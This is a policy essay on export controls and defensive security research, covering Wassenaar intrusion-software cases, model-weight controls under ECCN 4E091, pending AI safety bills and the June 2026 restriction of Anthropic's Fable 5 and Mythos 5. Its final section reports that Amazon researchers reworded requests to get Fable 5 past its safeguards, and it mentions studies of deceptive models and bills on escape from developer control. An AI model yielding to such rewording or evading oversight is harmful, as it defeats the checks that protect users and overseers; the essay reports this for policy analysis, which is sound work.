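Much of the case that the intrusion-software control hurt defenders rests on the 2015 comments to BIS, which were forecasts about a rule that never took effect. Documented incidents are better evidence because someone gave something up, although people who drop a project often have more than one reason. A measured fall in research output would be better still, but nobody seems to have measured this control's effect on output. The closest substitutes concern dangerous pathogens and legal threats from software companies.

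### HP and the Tokyo contest

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers win money by breaking into fully updated phones and browsers. Its main sponsor, HP's Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), bought every flaw that contestants demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the product's maker. In September 2015 the organiser of the mobile contest announced that HP would not take part in that November's event in Tokyo. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar*, Ruiu (2015) called HP's withdrawal the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording.

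In a written statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, HP blamed its withdrawal on the difficulty of getting licences in real time. Jewel Timpe, a senior manager at HP, told the security news site Threatpost that details of a flaw had to go from the researcher to HP and then to the product's maker during the contest, and that HP saw no quick way to license those transfers. Ruiu said HP had spent about a million dollars on legal advice, but Timpe would not confirm that figure.

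The trouble came partly from how Japan applied the control. Ruiu and Timpe found Canada's version much clearer, and HP still planned to sponsor the next contest in Vancouver.

The Tokyo contest went ahead without HP. Ruiu planned to give the flaws to the makers' representatives in Japan, so nothing would have to cross a border. SecurityWeek reported that one contestant, Guang Gong, showed that a malicious website could take over an Android phone through a flaw in the Chrome browser. Nobody knows what other flaws researchers would have brought if HP had been paying.

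ZDI returned to Tokyo in October 2016 "after taking a year off to do some paperwork", according to its announcement, which a forum user reposted (QuoVadis (2016), in *Presenting Mobile Pwn2Own 2016*). It paid researchers $215,000, eWeek's *At Mobile Pwn2Own, $215K Awarded for Android, iPhone Hacks* (2016) reported. By then Trend Micro owned ZDI, which eWeek's *Pwn2Own Hacking Contest Returns as Joint HPE-Trend Micro Effort* (2016) had described that February as in transition. The change of owner might have made HP less willing to take a legal risk in 2015, but HP did not mention it.

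ZDI came back before the Wassenaar members had changed the text of the control. A year of paperwork was apparently enough to solve the problem for a large company with lawyers, but that is still a heavy burden for running a two-day contest.

### The missing pages of a dissertation

Grant Willcox, an ethical hacking student at Northumbria University in England, tested EMET for his final-year dissertation. EMET was a free Microsoft tool that made flaws in Windows programs harder to exploit, including flaws with no patch yet. He adapted existing exploits to get past it, and one defeated all its protections on a fully updated computer. When he published the dissertation in 2015, he left out the pages describing the exploits.

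Willcox blamed both his university and export law. His supervisor and second marker worried that someone would use the exploits against companies. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) reports that the ethics review then ruled out publication because an attack would be "too risky for the University". Willcox told Threatpost that defying the university could have cost him his degree. He also believed he needed an export licence to share the exploits privately with researchers abroad, some of whom knew EMET well and could have given him feedback.

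Publishing the exploits would have taken them outside the export rules, but the ethics board forbade it. Sharing them with a few responsible people might have satisfied the board, but Willcox thought it would break the law if any of those people were outside Britain.

Willcox may have been wrong about the law, because the control did not cover exploits themselves, though it might have covered his explanations of how to build them. iTnews' *Researcher withholds exploit details over export control concerns* reports that nobody took legal advice. When Willcox asked the British customs authority, it referred him to another department.

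The university would probably have kept the exploits off the internet even without the Wassenaar control. Willcox said that even if the university had had time to read BIS's clarifications, its reluctance might have led to the same result. The control itself stopped him from consulting foreign experts, even though no official had threatened him.

These two cases make up most of the public record. Threatpost called Willcox's dissertation one of the few publicly reported casualties, and The Parallax cited only these two cases when it described the control's effects in 2017. Other people may have dropped work quietly, but two incidents with mixed causes cannot support an estimate of how many.

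### A measured loss, in another field

The best attempt to measure what security rules cost researchers comes from microbiology. US laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, called "select agents", must follow special rules. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces these rules to a 1995 case in which a man with white-supremacist ties ordered plague bacteria by post, using the letterhead of a nonexistent laboratory. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria. Congress first regulated transfers of select agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, it also regulated possession and required background checks for people who handled the agents. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had helped design the original rules.

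In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias, Casman and colleagues looked for damage from the two laws of 2001 and 2002 by comparing published research on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002. By most measures both fields had grown, with more papers, more authors and more collaboration between organisations.

The researchers then compared the number of papers with the amount of American funding. They also looked at *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that was not a select agent, to see whether research was becoming more expensive anyway. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) gives the results:

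| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (not a select agent) | 26 | 17 |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the team, said the price of research had risen by "maybe a factor of 5" for anthrax and 2 for Ebola. But the number of papers per million dollars also fell by about a third for *Klebsiella*, which was not under select-agent rules. If the number had fallen by the same proportion for anthrax and Ebola, a million dollars would still have bought about 11 anthrax papers and 9 Ebola papers. Compared with that, the actual cost per paper was nearly four times as high for anthrax and about one and a half times as high for Ebola.

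Even the smaller figures may overstate the harm done by the rules. The study could not match individual grants to papers. The anthrax letters also led to a surge in research funding at about the same time as the new laws, and output per dollar can fall after such a surge because new laboratories take time to build and new teams take time to publish. A comparison with *Klebsiella* corrects for this only if funding for *Klebsiella* research changed in a similar way.

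Interviews give some reason to think the rules had a real effect. Casman says in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some scientists told her paperwork made their work take twice as long, and that research money was spent on guards, cameras and walls. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that getting clearance for the highest-security laboratory took her about a month in 1998, but by 2010 new staff waited six to nine months just to enter the laboratory where they trained for it. However, Hensley's laboratory also had to follow the Army's own stricter rules.

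The study is only an analogy for software controls. Select-agent rules apply to physical samples, so laboratories must pay for locks and guards even if they send nothing abroad. A security researcher with a laptop has no such costs, and export controls mostly affect what they send to foreigners. Papers per dollar would also be a poor measure of security research, because much of it is unpaid or funded by bounties and often produces a fix rather than a paper. The method is still worth copying, since a simple count of papers would have made the field look healthy.

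### What surveys of security researchers found

The closest quantitative study covers legal threats to security research in general rather than dual-use controls. For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists to take a survey and got 110 usable responses. About half of respondents had feared legal action over their research, and 22 percent had received a legal threat. One respondent wrote that they had "sat on a vuln for a decade", and roughly a quarter of all respondents had changed or abandoned a project out of fear.

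To avoid leading respondents, the survey mixed its main question, about legal worries, with questions about four other possible reasons for not studying a product, such as a lack of computing equipment. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly that legal worries had stopped them as to agree strongly with the other reasons. But only 8 percent of those invited gave usable answers, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target, and those answers are hard to reconcile.

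The survey was mainly about lawsuits and warning letters, such as those companies send under American copyright and anti-hacking laws, so it does not show how many people changed their work because of export controls.

A more recent study suggests that export law is a smaller worry. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain. Some had abandoned projects or kept flaws secret for fear of legal trouble, and a stranger offered one of them a large sum for the undisclosed flaws. Contract law, especially websites' terms of service, was by far the most common concern, followed by anti-hacking law, copyright, defamation and fraud. The article does not list export control among the risks.

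This may mean that the 2017 exclusions worked, or that export law never worried most researchers much. Nobody ran the same interviews in 2015, so it is hard to tell which. The interviewers also warn that they did not design their study to produce statistics.

### What licensing did about spyware

Licensing can stop a sale only if the government is willing to refuse a license and the exporter obeys. The two companies the drafters most clearly had in mind show how each condition can fail.

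Italy gave Hacking Team a general export licence and withdrew it in spring 2016, several months after leaked documents exposed the company's customers. From then on, Hacking Team needed approval for each sale outside the European Union. Other governments could not have stopped the earlier sales, because no Wassenaar member can veto another's exports.

Germany was stricter, but prosecutors say the spyware exporter FinFisher evaded the rules. Germany has granted no licence for surveillance software since the EU-wide licence requirement took effect in January 2015, according to *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* by ECCHR, a human rights group that helped bring the case. Yet new versions of FinFisher's spyware kept appearing in Egypt, Myanmar and Turkey.

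In a statement quoted by the trade publication WorldECR (2023), Munich prosecutors said the licence requirement had "posed an existential threat" to FinFisher. They alleged that the group used companies in several countries to make its sales look legal while managing everything from Munich. If so, the control threatened the business enough to make evasion worthwhile, but did not prevent the sales.

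The export control did make it a crime to sell spyware abroad without a licence. German prosecutors opened an investigation in July 2019 and had FinFisher's offices searched in October 2020. They later seized its accounts, and the company filed for insolvency in March 2022, according to ECCHR. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four former executives with illegally selling spyware to Turkey's secret services, according to DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023). A court would still have to decide whether the executives were guilty. But the investigation helped to close the company, and the alleged offence depended on the export control.

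The process was slow. GFF, a German civil liberties group, thinks the exports to Turkey probably took place in 2016 and 2017, so the company kept operating for about five years afterwards. GFF blames complicated company structures for the delay, because they made illegal exports hard to prosecute.

### Blacklists and ordinary criminal law

The United States has relied more on restricting named companies. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru on the Entity List and said it would deny licences to supply them by default, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). The department later listed Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware (thetimes.gr, 2026). The Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, in 2024.

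An Entity List entry restricts a company's access to American supplies, which may make its spyware harder to build, but it does not forbid the company to sell spyware to its customers. Financial sanctions can do more damage because they block assets and prohibit most dealings with Americans. Neither measure requires the cooperation of Israel, which is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Controls that name companies usually hinder defenders less than controls that describe software, because a researcher can look up a recipient on a list instead of deciding whether a program is "specially designed" to defeat a protection. They hinder defenders more when the named company employs many researchers, as the IEEE discovered with Huawei. Officials also take time to add names. In September 2026, according to Techdirt's *entity list* page, American lawmakers were still asking the Commerce Department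 to list Appin, an Indian company that Reuters had linked to hacking for hire almost three years earlier.

The most severe result against a spyware executive came from laws unrelated to exports. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian and three others over the use of Predator in Greece. To Vima reports that their offences involved interfering with personal data systems and violating the secrecy of communications. A researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab said that no executive of a mercenary spyware company had previously received a prison sentence, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026). Dilian said he would appeal.

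A Greek court could punish spying in Greece, but people whose own government buys the spyware usually can't rely on local courts. This is the best argument for export controls, because they let a court in the seller's country act when the buyer's courts will not.

### Can anyone weigh the two sides?

Human rights groups have mostly argued for narrow controls. Privacy International wanted governments to license surveillance technology but warned that the rules could also cover research tools. It was somewhat reassured that officials did not want unnecessary work and that prosecutors could decline to pursue harmless cases.

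*Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security*, a 2015 essay by a security researcher, argues that such discretion is part of the danger. It gives governments power over public security research, which can discourage people even if officials never use it. Willcox's experience supports this point. Ruiu made the wider complaint to Threatpost, saying that the control "stops the good guys" and does nothing to the bad ones. The second claim is too strong, given the FinFisher case.

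Better evidence could come from comparing the EU, which applied the control in 2015, with the United States, which applied it only in 2022. A study could measure how many flaws researchers in each place reported to foreign companies, and how quickly, before and after each date. The growth of bug bounties over the same years would complicate the comparison. Governments could also publish how many licences security companies requested, how long they waited and how many spyware sales officials refused.

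The benefit of the controls is harder to measure. Investigators can count the infections they find, but many victims never learn they were hacked. A refused customer may also buy elsewhere, or the seller may move. Willcox first noticed the new rules when the exploit seller Vupen said it was leaving France for Singapore, which is not a Wassenaar member. If Vupen's customers could still buy from it there, the control protected nobody by driving it out of France.

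Even with good figures, it would be hard to weigh lost defensive work against prevented abuse, since a delayed security fix may expose millions of people to a small risk, while one spyware sale can put a dissident in prison. Governments could adopt the 2017 exclusions without settling that question, because the exclusions would not have exempted FinFisher's alleged sales to Turkish intelligence.

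## What have rules on model weights said so far?

When the United States first put AI model weights on its control list, it included nothing like the 2017 exclusions for people who report and fix flaws. The control was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 15 January, days before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced chips, but a smaller part created ECCN 4E091, the entry for weights. BIS never enforced that entry, but it shows in detail how officials would license the export of a model.

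### Why BIS chose the weights

BIS reasoned that the weights are the hardest part of a model to obtain independently. Developers often publish a model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), and outsiders can often reverse-engineer the supporting code. But without trained weights the model produces meaningless output, and training new ones takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more.

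BIS was also concerned that anyone holding a model's weights can more easily remove its safeguards, and it warned that a terrorist organisation that obtained the weights once might be able to use the model permanently. It placed no new restrictions on hosted access because it thought foreign customers could get most of the benefit without holding the weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security supported this with government assessments of what powerful models might make possible. The evasion it cited involved chips, which Chinese companies had bought through subsidiaries in other countries.

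### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 applied to any values a model had learned in training, if that training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count included later training such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular purpose, but not collecting and preparing the data.

BIS chose that threshold because models below it were already stored worldwide and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would have achieved little. It admitted that the amount of computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

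For researchers, a count of operations is easier to apply than the definition of intrusion software, because a developer knows roughly how much computation it used and nobody has to argue about what the model was "specially designed" to do. But the count doesn't distinguish a model that is good at designing pathogens from one that is good at translating novels.

The control also covered weights from other countries if the developer had trained the model on advanced chips subject to American export rules. A French company that used such chips in France would have needed an American licence to send its closed model to a Brazilian customer.

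### Open models and weaker closed models

The first exclusion covered models with published weights. BIS knew of no published model above the threshold at the time, and it judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". One benefit it named was that "small, independent research groups" could use them to study safety and defences against attacks. Defensive research therefore influenced the rule, but BIS did not apply the same reasoning to closed models.

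This left developers in much the same position as the researcher in Ohio, who can publish an exploit freely but may need permission to send it privately. A developer could have put its most capable model on a public website without a licence, but would have needed one to send the same file to a safety researcher in Zurich. BIS may not have worried much about this, because a company that has spent heavily on training a model rarely wants to give it away. BIS said the government would keep monitoring the risks of open models.

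The second exclusion covered closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when they could download a stronger open one. As open models improved, older closed models would have stopped being controlled without any change to the rule. An exporter could decide for itself whether a model qualified, using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a classification.

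The wording did not quite match this purpose, because the exemption was based on the amount of training and not on how capable the models were. A closed model was exempt if its developer had used fewer operations than were needed to train a model as capable as the best open one. Suppose an open model trained very efficiently, with 5 × 10^25 operations, outperforms an older closed model that took 2 × 10^26. On a literal reading, the closed model stays controlled because it used more operations, even though it is weaker. BIS presumably would not have wanted that result. A developer who noticed the problem might have asked for a classification before sending the file.

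### Fine-tuned models

Researchers often train an open model a little further, for instance to give it a hidden fault and see whether others can find it. The rule did not control the resulting model, even if the researcher kept it private, as long as the extra training stayed under 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If matching the best open model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would have been 5 × 10^25.

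Few research projects come near that amount, so this exclusion would have protected most of this work. It was broader than the relief for encryption source code, which applies only to published code.

BIS specified that a closed model whose weights were produced abroad stayed under control after fine-tuning or quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to make the file smaller. Companies that BIS had approved to run large data centres could fine-tune a controlled model, but with no more than 25 percent of the operations used in its original training.

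### Licences and the exception for allies

The licence requirement for weights applied to every destination, including Canada, which the rules on intrusion software exempt. BIS gave three different versions of its policy for deciding applications. In one passage of its explanation, it said it would apply a presumption of denial to "every license application" involving these weights. In another, it said it would apply a presumption of approval to a list of friendly destinations. The regulation itself presumed denial only for recipients headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, outside that list, and stated no presumption for the others.

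The list contained the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Switzerland, Israel, India, Poland and Singapore were not on it.

Organisations based in the listed places could receive weights without an individual licence under a new exception, License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). They could even hold the weights in other countries, except Macau and those under an American arms embargo, such as China. But they had to store them in a facility that met three sets of security guidelines:

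- **The building and its systems.** The data centre had to meet a standard equivalent to FedRAMP High, a demanding set of American requirements for government cloud services, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could have no windows, and the operator needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
- **Access to the weights.** The operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how quickly information could leave through each interface.
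- **Staff.** The operator had to vet anyone with unescorted access. It was supposed to exclude people who had worked for the government or military of an arms-embargoed country, and to look more closely at those who had worked for any organisation based in one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave data centres until January 2026 to comply with these guidelines. A large cloud company could probably have met that deadline, but a university computing centre would have struggled.

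### What cloud companies had to check

Most organisations that train large models rent at least some of the computers, so BIS added a "red flag" (a sign that a transaction may break the rules) to its guidance for exporters. The flag applied when a cloud company helped train a controlled model for a customer whose headquarters or parent company was outside the listed places. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, it had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

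BIS was mainly concerned about American subsidiaries of foreign companies, which could train a model in the United States and send the weights to their parent companies. A cloud company that ignored signs of such a transfer risked liability for aiding a violation. The check would rarely have affected safety researchers directly, since hardly any can afford to train a model of this size.

### Foreign staff and students

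Because BIS classed weights as technology, showing them to a foreign colleague in the United States could have been a deemed export. But the regulation exempted "permanent regular employees" of organisations headquartered in the listed places, so a Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of an American AI company could have kept working on its models without a licence. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models was harsher on foreign staff.

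BIS's explanation described the exemption more broadly, as covering anyone such an organisation employed. The regulation's narrower wording would have mattered to interns, visiting researchers and students. For example, the doctoral student from India whom an American chipmaker wanted to help with her research probably would not have counted as a permanent regular employee of her university. If an AI company had offered the university a closed model to study, the university might have needed a licence before letting her examine the weights. BIS did not offer her anything like the general licence it had created four months earlier for foreign researchers in quantum technology.

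### Two research transfers

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the model is stronger than any open one. The developer wants Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to examine the weights for dangerous abilities.

The model is above the threshold and neither exclusion applies, so the developer needs authorisation. The institute is in a listed country, so the developer can use AIA to send the weights without applying to BIS, provided the institute's storage meets the security guidelines. If it doesn't, the developer must apply. The application would probably be approved if BIS followed the presumption of approval in its explanation.

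The guidelines would also have affected how the institute did its research. If an interface let data out fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, BIS required it to be narrow and well defined, "such as for inference or fine-tuning". (Inference means running the model to get answers.) For a one-terabyte file, the limit is about 63 kilobytes a second. Sending the model questions and reading its answers would usually stay below that. Recording its internal activity produces much more data, so the institute would have had to design and review a special interface for it.

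This analysis does not depend on the institute's purpose, so a British advertising company with equally secure storage could have received the weights on the same terms.

If the developer had wanted to send the same weights to a university in Zurich, where a professor studies why models deceive their users, it would have needed a licence, which BIS would have refused by default. Switzerland was not on the list, so the AIA exception was unavailable however secure the university's computers were. A British university could have received the weights at a campus in Malaysia if the storage there complied, because the exception depended on where the recipient was headquartered.

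The professor's intention to publish would not have helped, because the weights, like the chipmaker's secret designs, are an input to the research. The professor could still have used the model through hosted access or studied the internals of a weaker open model, but the weaker model is a poor substitute if the deception appears only in the strongest models.

Under a presumption of denial, the developer could still have tried to persuade BIS that this university was safe, but nobody knows how often that would have worked. BIS expected the whole rule, including the much larger part on chips, to produce about 800 extra submissions, and the rule never operated long enough to test that estimate.

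### What happened to the rule

Exporters were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The protests were about the rule as a whole, so they are not good evidence that officials came to see the control on weights as a mistake.

The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that during that time it was unclear whether some parts were still valid, particularly those that restated older guidance. A cautious university lawyer checking the control list in 2026 would still have found ECCN 4E091.

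The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally deleted the entry in its rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule also removed several of the licence exceptions created in 2025, but kept one for chip manufacturing. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discusses chips and servers but does not mention weights.

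Sending closed weights abroad therefore no longer requires a licence just because the developer used a lot of computation. The professor in Zurich could probably receive them now if the developer were willing. Restrictions on particular recipients and uses still apply, and the Commerce Department can act without a list entry for weights. It restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, when 4E091 had gone unenforced for a year.

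### Other governments

The American entry was unusual, because neither the European Union's dual-use list nor Britain's named model weights in 2025. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including protecting the models against theft. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But the Act regulates models offered in Europe and does not require a licence to send weights abroad. It also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

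In 2020 China added some AI techniques, including personalised recommendation, to its catalogue of technologies whose export it restricts or forbids. The catalogue did not name weights, but an official could perhaps apply its broad descriptions to a particular model. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models.

### Bills that would stop a release

Members of Congress have mostly been working on a different power, which would let the government block the release of a dangerous model. One of the strictest proposals is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would bar advanced systems from interstate and foreign commerce until they met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).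 The Department of Energy would run the testing programme, including red teaming and third-party evaluations. The programme would also give Congress test results on which to base later regulation, according to the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a more prominent Senate draft in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text or settled how much power the government would have.

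Three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". States could adopt stronger protections. Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, said they were still seeking advice on the bill's wording.

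The bill could amount to a licensing requirement for publishing weights, depending on how its emergency power works, though the sponsors' announcement does not propose one. Nobody can recall published weights, so officials would need to examine an open-weight model before its release to use the power effectively. Making developers wait for that examination to finish would be close to requiring a licence, while requiring only notice would be a much lighter burden.

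AI companies have also proposed limits. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's launch if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. This standard is closer to what people fear than a count of operations, but applying it requires testing the model thoroughly.

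Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Obernolte and Trahan had earlier written a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also contained requirements for the most advanced models. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan decided to support it after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model.

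The fiercest arguments have been about open weights. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on them, Nvidia organised an open letter against the limits. According to Mike Masnick (2026), a critic of such limits, OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing benefits such as lower costs (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Companies that sell chips or build products on free models clearly stand to gain from open weights. BIS's 2025 argument that small research groups need open weights to study safety is less self-interested and more relevant to defenders.

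The bills would burden researchers in almost the opposite way to ECCN 4E091. The 2025 rule restricted private transfers but not publication, so it would have hurt the professor in Zurich but not someone who studied open models. A power to block releases could deprive researchers of open models when they have no other way to see a model's weights, without restricting private transfers to selected testers.

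If a bill defines a release to include any transfer outside the company, a developer might need the government's approval before giving its weights to an independent tester, even though the transfer is meant to find out whether the model is safe to release. The public accounts of the Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act do not mention an exemption for such transfers. There is still time to add one, because any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

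## What happened to defenders when the US restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent one company a private letter ordering restrictions that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable AI models, away from everyone who used them. That included people who were using them to find and fix security flaws. The bills before Congress would also let the government block a dangerous model, but through a much slower, public legal process.

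The company, Anthropic, had announced an early version of Mythos, called Mythos Preview, in April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave access to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous.

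### From the order to its withdrawal

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS can use such a letter to tell a single company that specified exports need a licence, without making a public rule. Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was needed. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that night.

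The company and officials began talks within days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The exemption also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

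Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026), he wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most powerful new models and a share of its computing power for testing.

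### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

An employer can check a worker's documents before sharing controlled technology, but Anthropic was offering Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and says it had no reliable way to verify their nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, whose connections look much like those of Americans. Anthropic would also have needed to know each user's immigration status, since people with green cards do not count as foreign persons. The order took effect immediately, so the company had no time to build such a check.

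Mythos 5 raised a different problem. Anthropic knew which organisations were using it, but many of them presumably employed foreigners. That is probably why the 26 June exemption expressly mentioned foreign employees.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic's staff had to wait two weeks for the kind of relief that BIS had built into its 2024 rule on advanced transistors.

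### What worried the government

Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that could help an adversary's military intelligence services. It was reasonable to fear that the models could provide such help. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, and its safeguards keep that ability from the public. A reliable way around all of them could have given a foreign intelligence service a very capable hacking tool. Semafor reported that officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

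The immediate trigger seems to have been a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had reworded requests to get Fable 5 to do some work on flawed code that its safeguards were supposed to block. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

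Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method had turned up a few minor, known flaws. When Anthropic later repeated the tests on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

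Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has apparently published nothing to counter it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. He said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extremely strong.

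### Moussouris's review and the open letter

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who had helped negotiate the Wassenaar exclusions and now sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her description of it. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 produced repairs, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing those repairs. Moussouris thought nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

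People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company was worried about "proofs of concept". The two descriptions are compatible, because a script that checks a repair often has to try the attack. The same overlap made the exploit for the German controller hard to classify. The researcher in Ohio can now email that exploit to Germany without a licence, but during the June restriction an engineer at the German company could not have used Fable 5 to write one.

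Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so her review is valuable but is only one person's reading. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, the administration responded by portraying her as a "radical Democrat", which does not answer her technical points.

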